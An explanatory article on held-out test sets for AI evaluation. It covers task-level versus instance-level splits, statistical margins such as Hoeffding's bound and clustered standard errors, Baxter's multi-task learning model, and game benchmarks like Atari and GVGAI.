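# Held-out test sets for certifying general capabilities in AI systems

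## What is a held-out test set, and what changes when whole tasks are held out?

A held-out test set is a collection of test material that neither an AI system nor its developers have used before the final evaluation. For most of the history of machine learning, this material consisted of new examples of a task the system had been trained on, such as new photographs for a program that labels photographs. Systems that run on language models now attempt almost any task a user can describe in words. To test how far that ability extends, researchers hold out whole kinds of task, tune the system on other kinds, and present its score on the held-out ones as evidence of general competence. People also use such scores as evidence that a system can't do something dangerous.

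### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the system's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. They compare scores on the *validation set*, also called the development set, to make choices such as how long to train and which candidate version to keep. They hold back the *test set* until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished system performs on new data.

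Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace what may be the first split into training and test data to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Around 1960, Bledsoe received punch cards carrying letters and digits handwritten by 50 people. He trained a program on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other 10. It got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

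A score on the 40 training writers would have been a poor guide, and an experiment in the same book shows why. Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, replace every label with a random one, and train an ordinary neural network on the result. The network still learns to fit the training photographs perfectly. On new photographs it errs 90% of the time, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Hardt and Recht write the difference as a *generalization gap*,

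$$\Delta_{\text{gen}}(f) = R[f] - R_S[f],$$

where $R[f]$ is the average error of a system $f$ over all the cases it might meet and $R_S[f]$ is its average error on the examples in hand. With random labels the second term is zero and the gap is the whole of the error. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh make the point with much smaller machinery: a line that is free to slope never does worse than a flat line on the data it was drawn through, even if the data are pure noise, because a slope of zero is always available and some slight tilt will nearly always catch a bit of the noise.

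Validation scores also come out too high, though here a person does the fitting. *Dataset splitting*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Cambridge, gives an example in which an existing method A gets 68% of 100 test items right and your own method B gets 64%. You then notice a setting you could change. Suppose you try twenty values of it, and none makes any real difference to B. If the mistakes are independent, the twenty scores will still scatter by about five points around 64, and the best will usually be above 70. If you reported that score, B would appear to beat A because of luck. Richard Duda and Peter Hart called this "training on the testing data" in a 1973 textbook that Hardt and Recht quote, and remarked that it often goes unnoticed until new samples arrive. This is why the rule is that developers make their choices on the validation set and use the test set, ideally,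 once.

### New examples or new tasks

An *instance-level split* holds out some examples of a task. For instance, a program might be trained on 212 + 96 and thousands of other sums, then tested on 417 + 286, which was not in its training data. A *task-level split* holds out a whole kind of problem. The program might be trained on sums and word sorting, then tested on counting how often a letter occurs in a sentence. A good score on the new sums is evidence that the program can add rather than just recall memorized answers, but it is almost no evidence that the program can count letters.

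*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports experiments similar to this example. They use Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate puzzles with checkable answers, and divide the puzzles into four sets: easy puzzles for training, new easy puzzles of the same kinds, harder puzzles of the same kinds, and puzzles of kinds not used in training, such as counting letters and counting primes.

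A model can do well on new examples of the tasks it trained on but poorly on held-out tasks, or the reverse. In *Gym-V* (2026), a study of models that work with images, researchers trained on one category of environment at a time and tested the model on held-out environments from all six categories. Some of this narrow training made the model worse on other categories, because it had learned a default strategy that worked only in the category it trained on. Testing on new examples from the training environments could not have revealed this. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced the puzzle library, a model trained on games did poorly on games but improved on algebra by 21.8%.

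Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, scored both kinds of split side by side. A web agent is a language model that operates websites by clicking and typing. A "goal", in their usage, is a task together with one particular random configuration, so their held-out goals are new instances of practiced tasks, while their held-out tasks are absent from the agent's training. Their small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first imitated a larger model and then learned by trial and error, on a suite of short browser exercises (MiniWoB++) and a suite of office chores (WorkArena). Its success rates, in percent:

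| | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| After training | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |

On MiniWoB++, the model gained 37.7 points on new goals and 26.9 on new tasks. The new tasks were easier for it from the start, so the bottom row alone makes it look as if nearly everything it learned carried over to them. On WorkArena the gains are 27.1 and 24.6, closer together than the final scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team did not train, scored 52.5% on WorkArena's new goals and 70.0% on its new tasks, so the columns differ in difficulty, by an amount that depends on the model. The team also chose which version of the model to keep by its score on the held-out goals, which makes those goals strictly a validation set.

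Papers use the word "task" loosely, so a reader has to check what the researchers held out. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) lists 60 held-out tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated setting for school science experiments. These are two new instances of each of 30 task types, all of which occur in training, so this is an instance-level split. *Multi$^2$* (2026) splits by goal template, the pattern that many individual instructions share. It replaces ScienceWorld's own split because tasks on opposite sides of that split could share a template.

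Four-digit addition could count as a new task or as a new example of an old one. Testers can decide how different the held-out material should be based on how general a capability they want to claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) sets out this principle for agents: the more general an agent's intended use, the more the held-out material should differ from the training material. An agent for one fixed job needs to be tested on new examples, an agent for a whole domain such as web browsing on new tasks, and an all-purpose agent on new domains. Of the eight benchmarks in the paper's survey that aimed at a whole domain, only one held out tasks or stated an intention to. Neither of the two all-purpose benchmarks held out domains.

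### What developers can tune

Anything developers adjust while watching scores on the tuning tasks can come to fit those tasks too closely. The model's weights are the most obvious example, but the same can happen with settings and prompts. Vattikonda and colleagues ran 1,370 configurations of ten settings, including the size of each learning step and the amount of randomness in the model's output. Developers can tune prompts, the written instructions that accompany a task, by hand. They read the failures, add a sentence, and run the tasks again.

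A system can also learn from its tuning tasks without any change to the model's weights, through changes to its harness, the software around the model that handles its memory, tools, prompts and actions. In *DarwinX* (2026), an automatic search rewrote the harness, guided by scores on 94 tuning tasks, while the model's weights stayed frozen. The researchers then froze the harness too and ran it on 41 other tasks. With the model Opus 4.8, the new harness solved 28 of them, compared with 25 for the original. Three extra tasks out of 41, with one attempt at each, is weak evidence of a gain, though a second model, GPT-5.5, also gained three.

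Of these, the developer's own knowledge is the hardest to keep free of the test tasks. WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, and when *AI Agents That Matter* appeared, an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with 35.8%. STeP's developers knew the tasks and had written routines for particular ones. For instance, to reach a Reddit user's profile, STeP adds "/user/" and the name to the current web address, a rule the developers wrote by hand rather than one learned in training.

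Commercial language models absorb human knowledge of this kind on a much larger scale. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by the AI researcher François Chollet, over 25,000 people work full time reviewing such models' failures and suggesting better answers. Even when a set of tasks is new to every version of a system, the developers may have learned from similar tests. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) scores agents on held-out families of scenarios, but gives an unusually direct warning against treating the result as an untouched final test, because the training curriculum and the measuring instrument were developed alongside earlier evaluations.

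### New to the system, or new to its developers

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He focuses instead on how well a system handles unfamiliar situations, and offers a vocabulary for grading that ability by how unfamiliar the situation is.

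*Local generalization* means handling new cases from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on many examples. Telling cats from dogs in new photographs is an example. *Broad generalization* means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. *Extreme generalization* means handling entirely new tasks across many domains, as humans can, when those tasks share only abstract features with anything met before. An instance-level split tests local generalization. A task-level split can test broad generalization if the held-out tasks are different enough from the tuning tasks, and something like extreme generalization if whole domains are new.

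Whether a task is new depends on whose experience counts. Chollet separates *system-centric generalization*, the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not encountered, from *developer-aware generalization*, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. A program made entirely of hand-written rules has never been trained on any task, so by the system-centric definition every task is new to it, including the ones its rules describe. By the developer-aware definition, the tasks its rules describe are not new, because the developers had already encountered them.

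When a system succeeds at a task its developers anticipated, some unknown share of the credit belongs to the developers, who worked out part of the solution in advance and built it into the system. When nobody involved anticipated the task, the system had to work out the solution itself from more general knowledge. The test items and the score may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the system was developed.

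That history is hard to establish. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that models now train on huge, barely filtered portions of the internet, so testers neither know nor control what a model was trained on, and even system-centric novelty is uncertain. Developers always know something about a well-known test, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles, even if only its format, so novelty to the developers is probably best treated as a matter of degree.

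It also doesn't always matter. *AI Agents That Matter* grants that STeP's design makes sense for its developers' purpose, which was to compose routines for fixed tasks known in advance. The 35.8% score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a forecast for web tasks in general.

### Three claims that a test might certify

To certify, in this context, is to vouch for something about a system on the strength of a test, and people vouch for quite different things. The most modest claim is that the system can do these tasks, meaning the ones in the test and others drawn from the same source. New examples are enough for that. Statistics can put a margin of error on the score, and it makes no difference whether the skill came from the weights or from a developer's rule, so long as the conditions stay as they were. (STeP's profile rule fails on the day the website changes its addresses.)

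A stronger claim is that the system is competent in general. The test tasks then have to represent an open-ended range of tasks that nobody has listed, so they must be new to the developers as well as to the system, and someone has to justify treating them as representative. For people, the justification is long experience of which abilities go together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will tend not to follow those patterns and will mix superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single domain. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, with no unified capacity underlying it. If the paper is right, passing forty unseen tasks is weaker evidence that an AI system will pass the forty-first than it would be for a person.

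Sometimes, though, the claim is that the system lacks some capability, such as breaking into a computer network unaided. This needs a different argument, because solving a task shows that the system can solve it, leaks and shortcuts aside, but failing shows only that this model did not solve it with this prompt, harness and budget. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, verified that a new harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC puzzles from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per task, so 31% had not been the model's limit. *AI Agents That Matter* cites a larger gain, from 0% to over 86%, when GPT-4 was given simple human feedback on hard programming problems. Anyone who argues from failure therefore has to show that the testers drew out the most the system could do, and that the dangerous act requires whatever the system failed at.

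Holding tasks out does little to support a claim that a system lacks an ability. Secrecy guards against scores that are too high, but the main risk for a claim of inability is a score that is too low. Training on the test tasks helps reduce that risk. If a system still fails after its developers have trained it on those tasks as hard as they can, that is better evidence of inability than failure at first sight.

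## What does a score on held-out tasks prove statistically?

A system that solves 60% of a held-out test might have solved 55% or 66% if the testers had happened to pick other items from the same source. Statistics can estimate how far the observed score is likely to be from the system's true success rate, which is its rate over everything the testers could have picked. The size of that margin depends mainly on how many independent picks the testers made. When the claim is about new tasks, the number of independent picks is often far smaller than the number of questions in the test.

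### Hoeffding's bound

The standard guarantee for a fresh test set comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Hardt and Recht appeal to it when they explain why testing on new data works at all. If a system averages $\hat p$ on $n$ items and its true success rate is $p$, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

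The testers must draw the items independently from the population that $p$ describes, and each score must lie between 0 and 1. Nobody may choose or change the system based on how it did on these items. Beyond that, it doesn't matter how the system works or how hard the items are.

The proof is short and shows what independence is for. Write $X_i$ for the score on item $i$. For any positive $\lambda$,

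$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X_i-p)}\big] \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

The first step applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, to the exponential of the total error. Because the items are independent, the average of the resulting product equals the product of the averages. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ because scores lie between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ gives $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and counting errors in the other direction doubles this bound. If items tend to succeed or fail together, the average no longer factors this way, and the bound can be badly wrong.

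Setting the right-hand side of the bound to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives a margin of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. A margin of ±5 percentage points then requires about 738 independent items. A suite of 55 independent environments, such as different games, gives a margin of about ±18 points. The 41 held-out tasks in *DarwinX* give a margin of ±21 points, so the new harness's 28 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to 90%.

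These margins are cautious because they hold however the scores are distributed. The familiar normal approximation, $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, needs only 385 items for ±5 points at a score of 50%, and gives ±13 points for 55 environments. However, *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that such intervals miss the true value too often on small benchmarks.

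Testing several systems costs surprisingly little, provided that someone lists them all in advance. With $k$ systems the 2 in front of the bound becomes $2k$, so 738 items cover twenty systems at once to within ±6.7 points. (Letting each score guide the next design breaks this guarantee.)

### The same questions, or new ones

A test score can estimate a model's performance on the questions in the test or on the wider universe of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The two estimates can be almost identical while their margins of error differ a lot. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

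Ye gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half. Rerunning the test will give exactly 50% again, so the score has no sampling error for those problems. But as an estimate of how the model would do on new problems from the same source, the score is as uncertain as the share of heads from one coin toss per problem.

In real tests, repeated runs of a model on the same problem usually give the same result. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating the 495 runs per model as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99. With correct intervals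 for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

Repeating the runs reduces only the part of the error that comes from the model's own inconsistency. On this test, even unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. The share of error due to inconsistency varies from task to task. NIST's announcement describes two tasks, word problems about small tables and logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, but their results varied more between table questions. A tester with more money would therefore do better to write new table questions and rerun the existing fallacy questions.

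### Why the task is the unit of sampling

Suppose a tester holds out 20 tasks of 100 items each. For a claim about new tasks, the sample size is 20 tasks, not 2,000 items. Adding a thousand items to one task would let the tester measure the system's skill at that task more precisely, but would add no information about its skill at unfamiliar tasks.

To put a number on this, let each task have its own true success rate, and let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of those rates between tasks. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the average variance of single item scores within a task. With $T$ tasks of $m$ items each, drawn independently, the variance of the overall score is

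$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Tm}.$$

Adding items to each task shrinks only the second term. For example, if a system has an average success rate of 50% and its rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, then $\sigma_b^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.21$. With 20 tasks of 100 items, the variance is $0.002 + 0.000105$ and the standard error is about 4.6 points. A tester who wrongly treats the 2,000 items as independent draws would calculate a variance of $0.25/2000$ and a standard error of 1.1 points, and so would report a 95% interval of about ±2 points instead of about ±9.

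| Tasks | Items per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 20 | unlimited | 4.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 |

One item per task would always be best if tasks took no effort to write. But writing and checking a new kind of task usually takes much more work than generating another item, which is presumably why tests with few tasks and many items are so common.

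Hoeffding's bound also applies to tasks. The average score on a task lies between 0 and 1, and the tasks are independent draws, so $n$ becomes the number of tasks. For 20 tasks the margin is ±30 points, however many items each contains. This is much wider than ±9 because the bound assumes nothing about how much scores vary between tasks. With only 20 tasks, a tester can't estimate that variance very precisely from the data.

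Even the correct interval describes an average over tasks, and someone about to give the system a new task may care more about that task. In the example, the system's success rate on the next task could easily lie 40 points above or below its average. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) constructs intervals for the next task, though for models' ranks rather than their scores. It treats the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, as tasks, and checks the predicted ranks against each new subject. Some subjects hardly help to rank models. In abstract algebra, the 15 models' rank intervals overlapped almost completely, whereas in high school macroeconomics they formed several clear groups.

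### Error bars in practice

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, brought the standard treatment of grouped questions to language model tests. Social scientists have long used *clustered standard errors*, which take the ordinary formula and add a term for questions that succeed or fail together:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \Big(SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

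$SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. If scores on questions about the same passage tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations tend to be positive and the clustered standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three published tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and clustering raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 grade-school math problems in several languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, where each passage has only three or four questions, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51. Because the clusters in DROP are passages, even 1.34 is the uncertainty about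 new passages in a reading test, not about new kinds of task.

Miller advises testers to report each score with its standard error and the number of questions and clusters. When two systems take the same test, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between them question by question. This usually gives a narrower confidence interval, since hard questions tend to be hard for both systems. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. The natural equivalent for held-out tasks is to calculate the difference on each task and treat the tasks as the sampled units.

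Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. Repeated runs then give identical results, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the same questions can't reduce it.

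Recent small tests have wide margins of error. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 60 tasks written by senior engineers, with three attempts at each. At a pass rate of 50%, they calculate a margin of ±7.3 points if all 180 attempts are independent, which they call the optimistic case. If the three attempts at a task always agree, there are only 60 independent draws, and the same calculation gives about ±12.7 points. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5, 52.2% to 50.6%, is well within both margins, while its 20-point lead over its predecessor, Fable 5.1, exceeds both. Even 60 may overstate the number of independent draws, because the tasks come from 25 code repositories and 38 of them use code from three companies. An agent that works well with one company's coding habits could therefore score higher on many tasks at once.

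Tasks can also cluster by benchmark, because each benchmark has its own style of construction and grading. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated these sources of variation in agent scores from 22 benchmarks. Part of a model's advantage is specific to a benchmark, and averaging over more tasks from that benchmark does not remove it. For nine of the benchmarks, they projected how reliably a test would rank models across varied tasks, on a scale where 1 means that scores vary only because of lasting differences between models. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Harnesses cause a similar problem, because different models do better in different harnesses. With the few harnesses available, even infinitely many similar tasks would have improved the reliability of rankings within a benchmark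 by at most about 0.10.

### Baxter's model of learning from many tasks

The discussion so far is about measuring a finished system. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) studies when training on some tasks should help with others. It treats a task as a probability distribution $P$ over questions and their correct answers. An *environment* is a distribution $Q$ over tasks, which sets how likely each task is to turn up. The learner draws $n$ tasks from $Q$ and $m$ examples of each.

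The learner uses these examples to pick a *hypothesis space* $\mathcal H$, a restricted set of rules to search when it is given a new task. In Baxter's example of handwriting recognition, straightening and centering each character first makes it easier for a program to tell A from the other letters, and B from the others. The same step should help with characters the program wasn't trained on. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for 2,600 new ones.

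The quality of a hypothesis space is the error of its best rule on a task, averaged over all the tasks that $Q$ might produce:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big].$$

Let $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal H)$ be the corresponding average on the training examples. Baxter proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis space open to the learner satisfies $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal H) + \varepsilon$, as long as there are enough examples of each task and the number of tasks is at least

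$$n \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8C}{\delta}.$$

The capacity $C$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose among. For a neural network that learns features shared by all tasks, the number of tasks the guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of shared weights. Each task needs fewer examples as the number of tasks grows, because examples from every task help the network learn the shared features. But the condition on the number of tasks, $n$, doesn't depend on the number of examples per task, $m$, so adding examples to each task can't satisfy it when there are too few tasks.

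This formula is impractical for deciding the size of a test. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, it requires more than half a million tasks even when $C = 1$ and the learner has nothing to choose. The constants are large because the proof has to cover every hypothesis space the learner might have picked. A held-out test doesn't have to cover them, because only one candidate remains once the tester freezes the system. Hoeffding's bound then requires 738 tasks for a margin of ±5 points.

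The guarantee is also only that the hypothesis space is likely to contain a good rule for a new task on average. The learner still needs examples of that task to find the rule. A language model facing an unfamiliar task with no examples is in a harder position, so evidence about its first attempts has to come from scoring first attempts. A low average error also doesn't rule out large errors on some tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to show that if the average error is at most 10%, no more than 20% of new tasks can have an error of 50% or higher, which is still a lot if some tasks matter much more than others.

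### Nobody has a distribution over all tasks

$Q$ is easy enough to specify for handwriting. For general competence, it would have to be a distribution over all tasks, and nobody has one, since there is no list of all tasks to draw from at random and no agreed way to weight them. Hoeffding's bound and Baxter's theorem both assume a draw from a population, so their guarantees cover only the population that supplied the test tasks. Hardt and Recht make the same point about ordinary generalization, which they describe as doing well on more data from the same source and "decidedly *not*" on data from other sources.

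The weights given to different kinds of task can change the score substantially. If a system succeeds on 90% of coding tasks and 40% of planning tasks, it scores 80% on a population that is four-fifths coding and 50% on one that is four-fifths planning. With enough tasks, a tester could measure either figure to within a point, but there would still be no fact about which one is the system's general success rate.

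If every conceivable problem is treated as equally likely, the *no-free-lunch theorems* show that, roughly speaking, no method beats any other on average. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, reply that this assumption is unrealistic. If very difficult problems are less likely to come up, some systems can be better than others across a wide range, and one can ask whether a system handles nearly everything up to a given difficulty. This seems right, and it means the theorems don't rule out general ability, but it doesn't establish how likely each problem is. They also note that their measures of difficulty and generality depend on the set of problems and systems used.

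More practically, testers can build a broad catalogue of tasks, draw from it at random, and treat the catalogue as the population. Large catalogues exist, at least for games. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2025) describes Ludii, which has over 1,000 board games and puzzles, and the General Video Game AI framework, which has over 100 arcade games. If a tester draws 200 Ludii games at random, and neither the system nor its developers have seen them, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of about ±10 points for the system's estimated score on the whole collection.

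That is better than a set of tasks that somebody happened to choose, because people can inspect the population, argue about it and reweight it. A company whose work is mostly coding could score each category separately and combine the results in its own proportions, although the score for a category with only ten tasks in the sample has a margin of ±43 points.

Still, a random sample only reflects the catalogue it is drawn from. The arcade framework has five levels for each game, and the levels share the same mechanics, so 500 levels amount to about 100 tasks. In a catalogue with forty variants of one board game, that game counts forty times. Compilers also favor tasks that a program can set up and grade easily, which leaves out much of what people do for a living. Zhou and colleagues built their programming test from the most recent public problems on one website, and they call it an idealization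 to treat these as a random sample from a larger population. Heiner and colleagues built every task around a point where a leading model had failed, so the best agent's score of 52.2% does not estimate the share of an engineer's ordinary requests it can handle.

The choices people make in compiling a test set can affect scores even when they try to repeat an earlier procedure exactly. Hardt and Recht report that researchers made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, by following the original procedures. Every model did substantially worse on the new images. If scores can differ that much between an image-labeling test and a careful copy of it, scores on a collection of games are weak evidence about an ability such as running a laboratory.

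A tester who guesses how much a catalogue of tasks leaves out can easily calculate how far a system's overall success rate could differ from its rate on the catalogue. Suppose the system's true success rate on the catalogue is 80%, and 30% of the tasks it will face in use are of kinds the catalogue doesn't contain. Its overall rate is 56% if it fails all of those tasks and 86% if it succeeds at all of them. To narrow that range, the tester has to learn something about the missing kinds of task, because testing on more tasks from the catalogue only makes the estimate of the 80% more precise.

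## How have researchers divided tasks into tuning sets and test sets?

Researchers who want to hold out whole tasks need many of them, and for a long time video games were the most convenient source. Each game is ready-made, with its own rules and score. Language researchers later used collections of questions, and agent researchers now use websites and office software. Researchers have separated tuning tasks from test tasks in quite different ways, so a good score means something different in each case.

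### Five Atari games for tuning, fifty for the test

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and tries to raise its score. The team wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent problems people might meet in practice, and made by an independent party so that the experimenters' biases could not shape them.

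"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" used five Atari 2600 games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) for all tuning and redesign. To build the test set, the researchers started with the 381 games then listed on Wikipedia. They kept the 123 that had their own page, offered a single-player mode and ran in the software, leaving out prototypes and adult-themed games, and then drew 50 of these at random. Because the draw was random, Hoeffding's bound implies that the share of the 50 games on which a method does well is probably within 19 percentage points of its share of all 123. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would run a method on the test games only once and not modify it afterwards.

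Holding out a game did not mean that the program played it untrained. On each test game, the program started learning from scratch. It played 5,000 practice episodes and then 500 more with learning switched off, and the team repeated the whole procedure 30 times. What carried over from the five tuning games was the design: how fast to learn, how often to try a random action, how to summarize the screen. So the experiment tested whether a way of learning works on games its designers hadn't tuned it for. It did not test whether a trained player can pick up a strange game cold. (The separation wasn't quite complete, either. Three of the five methods needed a picture of each game's background, which the team computed from sample play that began by following a human's moves.)

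On 40 of the 55 games, the learning programs beat simple baselines such as pressing one button throughout. In some of the others, including Tennis, doing nothing worked best, because a program that doesn't play can't lose points. Programs that used the software to simulate future moves beat both the learning programs and the baselines on 49 games, though they took about 15 seconds to choose each action.

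The split was useful in evaluating DISCO, a method that tries to sort objects on the screen into classes, such as fish and submarines. DISCO did reasonably well on the five tuning games, and a team that had looked only at those could easily have thought it a respectable method, but it did much worse on the unseen games. On Asterix, a tuning game, it averaged 755 points, against 860 for BASS, a cruder method that records which colors appear where. On Zaxxon, a test game, DISCO averaged 70 points, against 2,069 for BASS. Over all 55 games, DISCO was significantly better than BASS on 5 and significantly worse on 48.

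Later researchers often dropped the split. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reviewed how researchers had used the software, which had by then appeared in hundreds of papers. Some had chosen their settings based on results across the whole suite of about 60 games, which makes every game a tuning game and the average score a validation score. Others had chosen settings separately for each game, so the researcher supplied part of each solution. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) makes the same complaint about known games in general. A designer who knows which games are on the list can tune the whole system to them, beyond what the system learns by playing.

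The old console also always produced the same game from the same button presses, so a program could score highly by memorizing one long sequence of presses. Machado and colleagues added randomness to the software to prevent this, and recommended going back to separate tuning and test games.

### Games that didn't exist yet

The organizers of the General Video Game AI competition decided to make tuning to the test games impossible. Designers submitted their programs first, and the organizers then ran them on games the designers had never seen, which requires a new set of games for every event. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, illustrate the problem with earlier contests built on a single game. In a car-racing contest that ran for more than five years, the programs got faster largely because people added more and more engineering specific to that game.

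The games are small two-dimensional arcade games, written in a description language designed to make new ones easy to create. A program gets the positions of the objects on the screen but not the rules. In the main track, it also gets a simulator, and has 40 milliseconds to try out moves and choose one. The programs' designers could practice on ten public games, each with five levels. They could also submit their programs for a preliminary ranking on ten hidden validation games. Another ten hidden games decided the final result.

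Adrien Couëtoux won the first competition, in 2014. Couëtoux's program won 80% of its plays on the public games (40 of 50), 48% on the validation games (24 of 50) and 51% on the test games (256 of 500). The test games were probably harder for programs of this kind, because a standard search program that the organizers supplied as a sample also dropped, from 54% on the public games to 32% on the test games. Tuning to the public games therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop in Couëtoux's results.

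No program did well on every game, and six different programs came first on at least one of the ten test games. On the two games where the overall winner finished outside the top ten, a program that chose its moves at random came third in one and second in the other. The overall winner also got no points in Camel Race, a validation game in which the player has to reach the finish before its rivals. A program built around finding paths came first in that game but 13th in the final ranking.

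Later editions had similar results. In *General Video Game AI*, Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016) report that three very different approaches won the three contests of 2015, and that winners across all the contests to that point had won only about half their games. The eight single-player contests from 2014 to 2018 had five different winners. YOLOBOT, the only repeat winner, won four. It combines two specialized search methods, one for games that involve chance and one for games that don't, and checks which kind of game it is playing to choose between them. Its developers also entered it in a separate track that had no simulator, where it did poorly.

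The programs may still have had some ability in common. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analyzed the results of 23 programs from the 2015 competition. In 148 of the 154 game variants they could fit a model to, programs with higher overall ability were more likely to succeed. In the other six, the weaker programs did better. A program's overall ranking was therefore some guide to how it would do on a new game, but not a guarantee.

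The time limit was not the main obstacle either. In one study in the 2018 survey, giving the standard search method up to 30 times as much computing time improved its results only slightly.

### How many levels does one game need?

Researchers who split tasks by level rather than by game need only one game, because a computer can generate as many levels as they want. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun for this purpose, a simple game in which the player starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The team trained neural networks on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and then tested them on new levels with no further learning. Because the game stays the same, this is an instance-level split. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

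| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
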